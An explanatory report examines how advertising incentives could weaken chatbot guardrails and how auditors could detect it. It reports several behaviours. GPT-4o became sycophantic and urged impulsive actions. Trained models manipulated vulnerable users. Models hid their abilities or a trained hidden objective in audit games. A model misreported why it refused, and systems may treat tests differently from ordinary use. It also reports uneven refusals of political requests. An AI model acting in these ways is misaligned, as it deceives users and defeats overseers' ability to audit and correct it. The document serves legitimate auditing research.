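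Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed these models to be no worse than before. The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and, separately, using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Each helped in some settings, but in others did little or led to subtler manipulation. The researchers assumed the 2% figure and did not estimate how many real users are vulnerable. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025, and 2% of that is ten million.

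On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

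A new term in the formula had reduced the influence of the terms that protected users. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising did not override a guardrail here. But the episode is the best evidence that the reward mechanism can weaken a guardrail in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

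### Adjusting the model's activations

A company could also interfere with the model's calculations as it writes, without changing the prompt or the stored weights. Wu and colleagues pointed out that this would add very little to the cost of running a model, but that someone would first have to find the features inside it that correspond to a sponsor. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find those features and sell access to them, though it is a research proposal, not a known product.

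Language models process text in layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. As the model computes the next word, every neuron produces a number, called its activation, that affects later calculations. Some neurons make a particular brand name more likely to appear.

To find the neurons for a hotel chain, the researchers write several fill-in-the-blank sentences that the chain's name would complete. They estimate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of that name by turning its activation up from zero to its normal level in 20 steps. A neuron that promotes every hotel would be of little use to one bidder, so they correct for its effect on rivals:

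brand score = effect on the brand's name − average effect on competitors' names

When several advertisers compete for the same answer, the system ranks the neurons again, marking down any that strongly affect another bidder's brand. Each time the model produces a word or part of a word, the system doubles the activations of the highest-ranked neurons, then rescales the layer's activations to keep their overall size the same. The researchers settled on doubling after finding that multiplying by 1.5 or less had a weak effect, while multiplying by 3 often made the model repeat the brand name over and over.

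The auction sells the number of neurons to amplify. Each advertiser sees a menu of quantities and prices, including a free option with no amplification, and picks the option that gives it the greatest gain:

advertiser's gain = value of a click × estimated click rate − price

A separate neural network sets the prices from the other advertisers' bids. An advertiser's own bid does not affect its menu, so it has nothing to gain by misstating what a click is worth. The researchers train this pricing network to maximise the platform's revenue plus a score for the quality of the answer:

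platform's objective = revenue + w × answer quality

In one example, a user asks where to donate after watching news about a humanitarian crisis, and the Red Cross and UNICEF are the bidders. If the system amplifies no neurons, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly and the charity pays nothing. If the Red Cross pays 0.372, on a scale where a click is worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder, the system amplifies 200 neurons and the answer adds details and a link to the charity's website. If it pays 0.4191, the system amplifies 700 neurons and the answer mentions the Red Cross much earlier. All three answers look reasonable, and none contains anything that resembles an ad.

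Yun and colleagues tested the amplification with 100 pairs of bidders on three small open models, and with 20 groups of three bidders on one of those models. The more neurons they amplified for a brand, the more often the answers mentioned it. Amplifying a rival's neurons had a smaller effect. Raising w, the weight on answer quality, improved the users' score but reduced revenue, in one setting to zero.

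The protection for users is therefore real but narrow. The quality score is the average of a language model's ratings for relevance and coherence, and does not cover harm or disclosure. A fluent recommendation of a payday loan to someone who needs rent money could score well on both ratings. An ad label would also be hard to place, because the amplification can affect the whole answer and there is no separate ad to mark.

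An inspector who ran a copy of the weights with the ordinary prompt would find an unbiased model, because the amplification happens in the program that runs the model. The evidence would be in that program, in the lists of neurons for each brand, and in the auction's records. Comparing activations in the live system with those in a clean copy would also reveal the change.

### Other designs for ads inside answers

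Researchers have proposed several other ways to sell advertisers influence over a chatbot's answers, or space within them. None is known to have become a product either. The proposals differ mainly in how much of the answer an advertiser can affect and in how they define the user's interest.

*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each advertiser an adjustable "strength". In its food court example, a low setting produces a reply that names two suitable restaurants, while a high setting produces "Hands down, the BEST choice is Thai Spice Garden." The system looks for the combination of strengths that maximises the sum of the advertisers' value and the user's satisfaction, then applies it for the next hour or day. A large enough gain for advertisers can therefore outweigh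 a loss for users, and the sum does not rule out any particular harm.

In Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, ads compete with ordinary, unsponsored material for a place in the answer. Each ad must clear a minimum bid:

minimum bid = value of the unsponsored material ÷ relevance of the ad

An advertiser must bid twice as much for an ad that is half as relevant. The system then chooses among the remaining sources with an exponential rule like the one in the loan example. A penalty limits how far bids can move the answer from what relevance alone would produce. This should keep out ads for folding chairs when someone asks about rent. It would do less to keep out the payday lender, whose product is highly relevant but still bad for the person asking.

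*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that better protects a chatbot's answers from advertisers' influence. The chatbot writes an answer without ads, and the system then inserts finished ads between the sentences, leaving the original text unchanged. The company can screen the ads in advance and mark them clearly. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they do not need to see what the user wrote. The design still depends on a placement guardrail to keep a lender's ad away from someone in debt, but an inspector could check its main promise, that ads do not alter the answer, by comparing the text before and after insertion.

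Labels alone may not make such ads welcome. In a survey of 48 people that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 human judgments on where to place an ad in an otherwise unchanged answer. People generally preferred less visible positions, and labelling the ad as sponsored shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. Advertisers want their ads to be seen, so the company faces a conflict even over where to put an honest, labelled ad.

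Ai and colleagues also asked eight leading language models to make the same judgments. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, and their preferences differed systematically from people's. These results cast doubt on any design that uses a language model to stand in for the user, including neuron auctions and the food court system. Giving users' interests a large weight offers little protection if the system measures those interests badly.

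### Choosing which version to launch

A company can favour advertising when it chooses which version of a model to launch, without putting it in the prompt, the reward or the activations. Developers usually produce several candidate versions. They may run an A/B test, in which some users get the current version and others get a candidate, and compare the results. If the company launches whichever candidate earns the most, any behaviour that brings in money is more likely to survive.

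A rough calculation shows how repeatedly launching the highest-earning candidate could weaken a guardrail. The highest earner of four candidates will on average earn about one standard deviation, a measure of the spread between candidates, more than the typical one. Suppose the correlation between a candidate's revenue and its rate of guardrail violations is a modest 0.3, a figure made up for illustration. The winner's violation rate will then average about 0.3 standard deviations above that of the candidates as a whole. If each round starts from the previous winner and the spread stays the same, five launches will raise the rate by about 1.5 standard deviations. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A safety test that blocked bad candidates would slow or stop the drift.

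OpenAI's account of the sycophancy failure shows how good test results can outweigh a warning. Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, it had only the testers' impression to weigh against the favourable results, and it launched the model. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

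A company would be more tempted to choose a model by ad revenue than by thumbs-up ratings, because its finance department can calculate how much revenue it would lose by choosing a different one. An inspector could not tell from the final weights why the company had picked them over the alternatives, and would need the test results, the record of the launch decision and, ideally, the checkpoints of the rejected candidates.

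Neither these experiments nor OpenAI's account shows a deployed chatbot overriding a guardrail for the sake of ads. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsored prompts themselves. El and Zou, like Williams and colleagues, trained small models on simulated audiences. GPT-4o's guardrail against flattery failed in public, but under pressure from user feedback. The evidence shows that most of these mechanisms work, but not whether any company has let advertising trigger them.

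### Whether lost trust would cost more than the ads earn

A company that depends on users' trust has a reason to prevent this. Users who suspect that a chatbot is working for its sponsors may leave, and the company would then lose their subscriptions and future ad revenue. Two economic models published in 2026 examine when the threat of losing users is strong enough to deter the company.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, question by question, whether to include an ad. An ad brings in money at once. An answer without one earns nothing immediately but makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The best policy in their model comes down to a comparison:

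show an ad if: revenue from the ad now > future revenue lost by showing it

In the simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers more slowly. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up the loss. Competition strengthened the case for showing fewer ads, because dissatisfied users could switch to another company.

This supports the view that a far-sighted company would limit its ads, but it is less reassuring about guardrails. The comparison applies to each question separately, so a company could keep most conversations free of ads and still show them where they pay best, which is likely to include questions about borrowing money. Zhang and colleagues also assume that seeing ads makes users more willing to pay for an ad-free subscription, which gives the company some reason to annoy them. Most importantly, the model includes users'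 reactions to ads they have seen but leaves out the effects of bias they cannot detect.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, consider a company without competitors that sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of every plan. Ads make the service less useful, for instance by steering users towards products that suit them less well. The company may accept that loss and can even profit from it, because when its cheaper plans with some ads get worse, subscribers to its ad-free plan are less tempted to switch to them. It can then charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it.

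The same model also supports an argument against banning ads. Ad revenue can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise have none, and in some settings a moderate limit on advertising leaves consumers better off than either a ban or no limit. Without that revenue, the woman behind on her rent might have no chatbot to ask. But this argument concerns how many ads to allow, and neither model includes a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

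Ji and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted the AI less when told that a product was advertised, even though they had explicitly looked for that product. An honest label can therefore reduce trust in the company immediately, while a hidden bias does so only once someone discovers it. Fear of losing trust strongly deters crude or conspicuous advertising but only weakly deters subtle changes to an answer.

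The sycophancy failure fits this pattern. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout, once early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Borrowers would be much less likely to notice if a chatbot began recommending an expensive loan to 18% of them instead of 5%.

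## How much can outsiders learn by using the chatbot?

If a chatbot began recommending an expensive loan to 18% of people instead of 5%, a single borrower could not tell. A tester with no access to weights or code would have an 80% chance of detecting the change by comparing about 90 conversations from before it with about 90 from after.

One argument for black-box testing is that chatbots harm people through what they tell or show them, which anyone with an account can record. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because nobody can dispute where the evidence came from. A record of a chatbot sending a person in debt to a payday lender shows what the system did, whereas an inspector who finds a worrying line in the training code still has to show that it affected an answer.

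The test also works whichever mechanism weakened the guardrail. If a company replaced a sponsored prompt with an advertising term in the training reward, the tester could keep sending the same questions. Such tests expose no trade secrets, are cheap enough to repeat often, and can cover situations no user has yet encountered.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights was right that a single user cannot tell whether a chatbot's answers lean towards a product, but a large test can detect this. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn why the answers lean that way. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, although they think auditors often do not need access to the whole training process.

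### Comparing accounts with and without ads

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT shows no ads to users on its Plus, Pro and business plans. A tester can therefore send the same prompts from free and Plus accounts, describing situations that a guardrail covers, such as debt, loneliness or stopping medication. The tester starts a new conversation for each prompt and sends each matching pair at the same time from the same country. The tester then removes the ads and account names so that graders cannot favour either plan. The difference between the two plans' failure rates is the effect of being on the ad-supported plan, which is not necessarily the effect of the ads.

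Small differences in wording can change what a tester finds. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a user's request of about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A tester who asked for every answer as a table to make grading easier might find no bias in a chatbot that steers people toward sponsored products when they ask in the ordinary way.

Testers can also buy ads. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a study in which researchers posed as a Facebook advertiser and ran ads for real job listings to measure discrimination in who saw them. OpenAI's self-service Ads Manager might allow a similar test of whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. A tester could advertise a product only on randomly chosen days and ask ChatGPT about it throughout. If the answers were more favourable on the days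 the ads ran, the random timing would rule out most other explanations. The test would detect answers that changed with the ad auction, but not a preference that OpenAI had trained into the model months earlier.

### Simulated users and volunteers

The ads a person sees depend on more than the latest prompt, so researchers often create "sock puppets", which are accounts for invented people. The accounts differ only in the characteristics the researchers want to compare. Software operates them all consistently, and the researchers record what appears on each one. Running several identical accounts shows how much the results vary by chance.

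Much of the experience with this method comes from social media. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used 24 automated accounts to study how TikTok ads varied with age, gender and income, using device price as a proxy for income. The researchers based the accounts' behaviour on data donated by real TikTok users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents to play invented people whose characteristics are drawn from survey data. The researchers compare results for the same invented person under different conditions, so any bias in the agent's behaviour should cancel out.

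Sock-puppet accounts take a lot of work to run. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) reports an audit of how TikTok profiles minors and shows them ads. The researchers had to keep TikTok from banning the accounts, simulate users' locations and behaviour, and watch the agents continuously. The main data collection covered four topics in one location for ten days.

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outside auditors may need users to donate theirs. Volunteers have real histories that invented accounts can't match. They should share whole transcripts, because they may not notice when a chatbot has subtly steered them. But people may be least willing to donate the conversations that matter most, those about despair or debt. Donated conversations also don't show how the chatbot would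 have answered without ads.

### Checking which model is answering

A tester needs to know whether the same model serves two accounts to interpret a difference between them. Researchers have developed tests for this, mainly to catch services that advertise one model and run a cheaper one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a model gives some numbers far more often than others, and the most frequent numbers differ from model to model.

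The tester first puts simple questions to a trusted copy of the model, such as asking for a random animal or a coin flip, and repeats each one up to 30 times. The tester then puts the same questions to the service under examination and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(average of the two distributions) − average of their separate H values

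H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and the other 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. The tester averages the divergence over all the questions and concludes that the models differ if the average exceeds a threshold.

Bruckner tested the method on 165 models, using ten questions in four languages. At the threshold where both error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. A shorter version with about 120 queries had an error rate of 10.6%. Collecting all the data cost $34.44.

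Other methods test whether a service has changed over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. It uses the probabilities that some services report with each word. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the words. It finds prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so even a slight change to the model can alter its answer.

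These methods work on APIs, the interfaces through which software developers use a model. Bruckner's test requires control of the system prompt and of how randomly the model chooses its words, and it switches off any reasoning before the answer. ChatGPT's ads are in the consumer app, where testers lack that control, so the methods would need adapting. They also detect only that a model has changed, not whether the cause was, for example, a safety update, a cheaper way of running the model, or a reward that favours advertisers.

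### How many conversations a test needs

Imagine that a guardrail fails in 2.0% of conversations without the advertising objective and 2.5% with it. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed to detect the rise is:

conversations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.020 and p₂ is 0.025. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real rise, at 80%. The result is about 13,800 conversations in each group, or 27,600 in all. Software can run that many conversations and help grade them.

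A much smaller test could be worse than none, because the company could present a negative result as proof that its guardrails had held. That result would be likely even if failures had risen, since a test with 1,000 conversations in each group would detect the rise only about 12% of the time. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. A regulator could reverse the burden by presuming that failures had risen by at least half a percentage point until the company showed otherwise. If the true rates were both 2.0%, showing with 80% power that any rise was smaller than this would take about 9,700 conversations in each group, so a company that tested too little would fail to overturn the presumption.

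Detecting changes in rare but grave failures takes far larger samples. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user in 2 of every 100,000 relevant conversations, detecting a rise to 2.5 would take about 14 million conversations in each group. A smaller test that finds no failures is only weakly reassuring. After 13,800 conversations without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,600, which would mean more than 200 failures in a million conversations with people in crisis.

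Testers need fewer conversations if they choose difficult prompts. If the guardrail's failure rate on those prompts rises from 20% to 25%, about 1,100 conversations in each group are enough to detect the change. The testers would then know that the guardrail had weakened, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

Testers need even fewer conversations if they know which users are at risk. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues described earlier, a model learned to give bad advice to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If the failure rate for such users rose from 2% to 27% and stayed at 2% for everyone else, the overall rate would rise to 2.5%. Detecting that rise by testing everyone would still take 13,800 conversations in each group, while testing only the affected users would take a few dozen. It is hard to know which users to imitate, and the company's own data may be the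 best guide.

### Who sees the ads

The article by Friedler and colleagues draws on *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the most detailed outside study of ChatGPT's ads so far, which Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers used neighbourhood demographics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

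Accounts linked to lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, regardless of race. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower. Compounded over a $50,000 difference, the richer account's odds would be about 36% of the poorer one's (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

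The study could not establish why income made a difference. Advertisers may have targeted certain groups, the ad system may have valued them differently, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. Any of these could have happened without anyone intending to show poorer people more ads. Telling these explanations apart would require the advertisers' targeting settings and the auction's records.

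The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. This supports OpenAI's promise about labelling but does not settle whether the answers are independent of the ads.

Outsiders can test placement guardrails more directly, because they can see both the conversation and the ad. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, analysed 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States for SE Ranking, a search marketing company. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT showed ads on 28.76% of prompts about news and politics and 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% of healthcare prompts in Google's AI Mode.

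These figures do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's assurance to users that ads cannot appear near personal health, mental health or politics. A commercial healthcare prompt may be a question about electric toothbrushes, which reveals nothing personal. To check the assurance, a tester would write prompts that clearly fall under the rule, others that clearly don't, and some in between. An ad beneath a user's account of their own depression would be good evidence of a breach, and the tester could obtain it without inside access.

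The two studies also show how much an ad rate depends on the prompts. Lurie and her co-authors collected about three ads per 100 conversations, while SE Ranking found ads on about one in four prompts. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports ads in almost half of gaming conversations among US desktop users. None of these figures is the rate for ChatGPT as a whole.

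### A pattern without a cause

In its July 2026 study of political speech, the Oversight Board found a clear pattern in chatbots' behaviour but could not establish its cause. In March 2026 it gave ten models from six companies seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, and repeated each request five times. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. Software sorted these into refusals and compliance, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

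Five of the places, including China and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five do not. When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. The gap varied widely between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about the restrictive places and 0% about the permissive ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23%.

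The Board listed several possible causes, including biases in the training data, later safety training, and deliberate restrictions. It could not tell from the outputs which were responsible, and the models' own explanations did not help. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it could not create a protest flyer about the Saudi crown prince "or any other specific political leader", yet it produced all five requested flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A chatbot's account of whether a sponsor influenced its answer would be equally unreliable.

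The Board could urge companies to investigate the pattern without knowing its cause. But a regulator has to establish the cause before accusing a company of letting advertising override a guardrail, because the accusation is partly about the cause.

The Board also aimed to test the underlying models rather than the products people use. It accessed them through APIs and switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters. A test for the effects of advertising has to include the consumer app, because the ads and the company's own filters operate there.

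### Which limits a better outside test could remove

Companies can shut researchers out. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, cites three cases from social media. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot company could likewise ban simulated accounts. Researchers would need a legal right to keep testing, because neither better test design nor inspecting the weights would solve this problem.

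A company could also recognise a test and treat it differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual queries and send them to the model it claims to run. Bruckner guards against this by using everyday questions and rewording them each time. Guardrail testers can likewise write as ordinary users do, from accounts they also use for ordinary conversations, and compare the results with donated transcripts. If failures were much more common in the transcripts than in tests of similar situations, the system might be treating the tests differently.

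Better outside tests can therefore be much harder to recognise, but they cannot rule out recognition entirely. A model may respond to signs of a test in the prompt even if nobody at the company intended it to. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks a model's identity using ordinary prompts, which are hard to recognise as a test, but it needs a copy of the claimed model to score the answers, and outsiders have no copy if the weights are secret.

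Personalisation mainly makes outside testing more work. OpenAI's ad system can draw on a person's past chats, which a new account does not have. *The DSA's Blind Spot* acknowledges that its test accounts were new and that each expressed a single interest, unlike those of real teenagers. Testers could maintain accounts for months, give them several interests and check the results against volunteers' data. That would remove most of the difficulty for common kinds of user, though testers might still miss a small group whose vulnerability they had not thought of.

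Simultaneous experiments are harder to study from outside. In October, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on trials of additional ads, and companies often test several changes at once on different groups of users. If an experiment covered 5% of users and raised the chatbot's failure rate for them from 2% to 12%, the overall rate would rise to 2.5%. A tester with enough accounts might notice that the chatbot failed unusually often on a few of them. To find out whether those accounts were in an advertising experiment, an inspector would need the company's records, kept outside the weights, of which version it assigned to each account.

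The comparison between free and paid accounts has a similar weakness, because companies may run different models on different plans. The free plan may give poorer answers because of ordinary product design rather than ads, since a company can profit from making its cheaper plans worse, as in the economic model by Ji and colleagues. Tests of model identity could show that the plans use different models, but not how the free plan's model would behave without ads. The company could fix this by giving testers accounts that use the free plan's model with the ad system switched off. This would require the company's cooperation, but not access to its weights or code.

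If a company trained a single model with an advertising term in the reward and used it on every plan, comparing paid accounts with others would show no difference, because paying users would get the same weakened guardrail. Researchers could compare current answers with ones saved before the ads arrived, but models change for many other reasons. A proper comparison requires a model trained without the advertising term, which outsiders cannot build unless they have the company's weights, code and training data.

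## What would access to the weights add?

An inspector with a copy of the weights can run the model privately, as often as the budget allows, with the company's filters on or off, and compare it with an older version. The inspector can also examine the calculations that lead from a question to an answer. For advertising, a useful test of these powers is whether the inspector can determine if the model favours sponsors when a user is vulnerable, such as when a tenant who is behind on the rent asks about loans.

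Much of the case for such access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, in which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that an AI system accepts so many possible inputs that no finite number of queries can establish for certain how it will behave. Testers have to guess which prompts matter, so their findings partly reflect their guesses. They also cannot tell from queries whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it, and a developer who knew the test prompts could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that auditors with the weights can find failures more efficiently, trace them to a part of the system, and gather evidence that a failure is absent.

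Their paper surveys existing methods but does not test them against one another on the same task. It makes a strong case that access to the weights allows more kinds of test, but does not show how much more those tests would find in practice. Later experiments on this question have had mixed results.

### Searching, reading and steering

Most simply, access to the weights would make the model's behavior easier to measure. An inspector could feed in the tenant's conversation, add the words "You could borrow from", and read the probability that the sponsor's name comes next. An outsider, who sees only the words the model produces, might need hundreds of repeated conversations to estimate the same number. The inspector would still need many different conversations to learn how the model responds to tenants in general, and some companies' interfaces already report these probabilities without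 access to the weights.

Gradients require access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how much a result would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training, but an inspector can use them to adjust the prompt instead. The inspector picks a target, such as an answer that recommends the sponsor's loan without mentioning its cost, and calculates which changes to the prompt would make that answer more likely. The inspector then swaps in new words and repeats the calculation. Words can't be changed slightly, since there is nothing halfway between "rent" and "debt", so the methods for language models rely on approximations or try many substitutions.

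Casper and colleagues note that such searches often produce prompts that look like gibberish. If nonsense makes the chatbot push a loan, that is poor evidence of how it treats tenants. An inspector would have to restrict the search to messages that a person in difficulty might plausibly write, then check whether the same messages also make the chatbot push loans from lenders who do not advertise. Outsiders can do some of this without the chatbot's weights. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from researchers who ran the search on an open model and tried the results on the closed one.

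An inspector can also read the model's activations. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property:

probe score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and w and b are numbers that the inspector fits to labelled examples. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of even-handed answers.

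The argument works less well for vulnerability. A good chatbot has to register a user's distress to respond carefully, so a probe should detect hardship even in a chatbot that doesn't exploit it. Activations can hold information that the answer leaves out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to state a user's gender while its activations carried strong signals of it. But to show that the model exploits hardship, the inspector must connect the hardship signal to the sponsor's name.

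Steering is a way to test that connection. The inspector takes conversations with people in hardship and similar conversations with people who are comfortable, and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

steering vector = average activation (hardship) − average activation (no hardship)

Adding this vector while the model answers an ordinary question about loans should make it respond as though the user were in difficulty. If the sponsor's name then becomes more likely but its rivals' names do not, the model is treating hardship as a reason to name the sponsor.

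Steering is hard to do reliably. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in 16 language models. A steering direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but they pointed out that a user wouldn't know the trigger. An inspector of advertising is better placed, because they already suspect that the trigger is a user's vulnerability. Steering can also damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests miss, so an odd recommendation may show only that the inspector steered the model too strongly.

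### Bringing out hidden behaviour by training

An inspector can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers exposed hidden behaviours in controlled settings. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the training examples need not closely resemble it. This would suit an inspector who suspects favouritism but does not know which users or products it affects, although nobody has yet compared the method thoroughly with its alternatives.

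Auditors can have a method that works and still fail to reach the right verdict. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that hid their abilities, and another had to identify them under time pressure. Black-box tests missed the hidden abilities because the models imitated weaker ones. The second team classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once it was allowed to train them. Yet training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of every model that was hiding it. Probes looked promising, but the team struggled to interpret and validate their results and did not trust them.

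When an inspector uses fine-tuning to test for advertising, it can teach a behaviour as well as reveal it. A copy of the model that promotes loans after training on examples of loan promotion may have learned to do so from those examples. The inspector needs to fine-tune a version from before the ads on the same examples and see whether the newer version learns faster.

### Comparing checkpoints from before and after the ads

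An old checkpoint is worth much more than a file of old answers, because an inspector can ask it questions that nobody thought of at the time. Running both versions on the same conversations also corrects for the fact that people short of money hear more about loans from any chatbot:

change in favouritism = (sponsor rate for vulnerable users − sponsor rate for others) after ads − (the same difference) before ads

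Suppose the older model recommends the sponsor to 6% of vulnerable users and 4% of others, and the newer model to 12% and 5%. The gap between the two groups has grown by 5 percentage points, from 2 to 7, so the newer model favours the sponsor more among vulnerable users. If the gap for lenders who don't advertise grew as much, the cause is probably a general change in the model's answers about debt.

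The inspector can also compare the two versions' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this by running 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model before and after extra training. It subtracts the pre-training-run activations from the later ones at each of the first five tokens, averages the differences over all the samples, and translates the result into words. For a model given extra training on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the sample text had nothing to do with money.

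The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the extra training had been for. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The tests covered 33 specially trained models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

If the same method found a lender's name in a commercial chatbot, the company would have to explain why it was there. But the traces were clear because every training example shared a theme, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in ordinary text. A chatbot company's updates cover many unrelated subjects, and a preference for sponsors would be a small part of them. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that no preference existed.

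*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding behaviours that an auditor was not told to look for, but it requires a clean reference model for comparison. The method uses only activations, so the auditor never has to make the model produce harmful answers, and it picked up a censorship-like signal in some released models. For ChatGPT, the obvious reference is the last checkpoint before ads arrived. But if OpenAI was already tuning for daily users by then, as reports cited by Hitzig suggest, that checkpoint already reflects other commercial pressure.

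Several months of other changes also separate the two versions. An inspector could narrow the search by comparing checkpoints saved just before and just after each training run. But a single run usually has many aims, so someone would have to repeat it without the advertising term to isolate that term's effect.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic published the best-known trial of this kind of audit. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

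The objective partly resembles advertising optimisation, since the model wrote answers to score well, sometimes at the user's expense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic created the model. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

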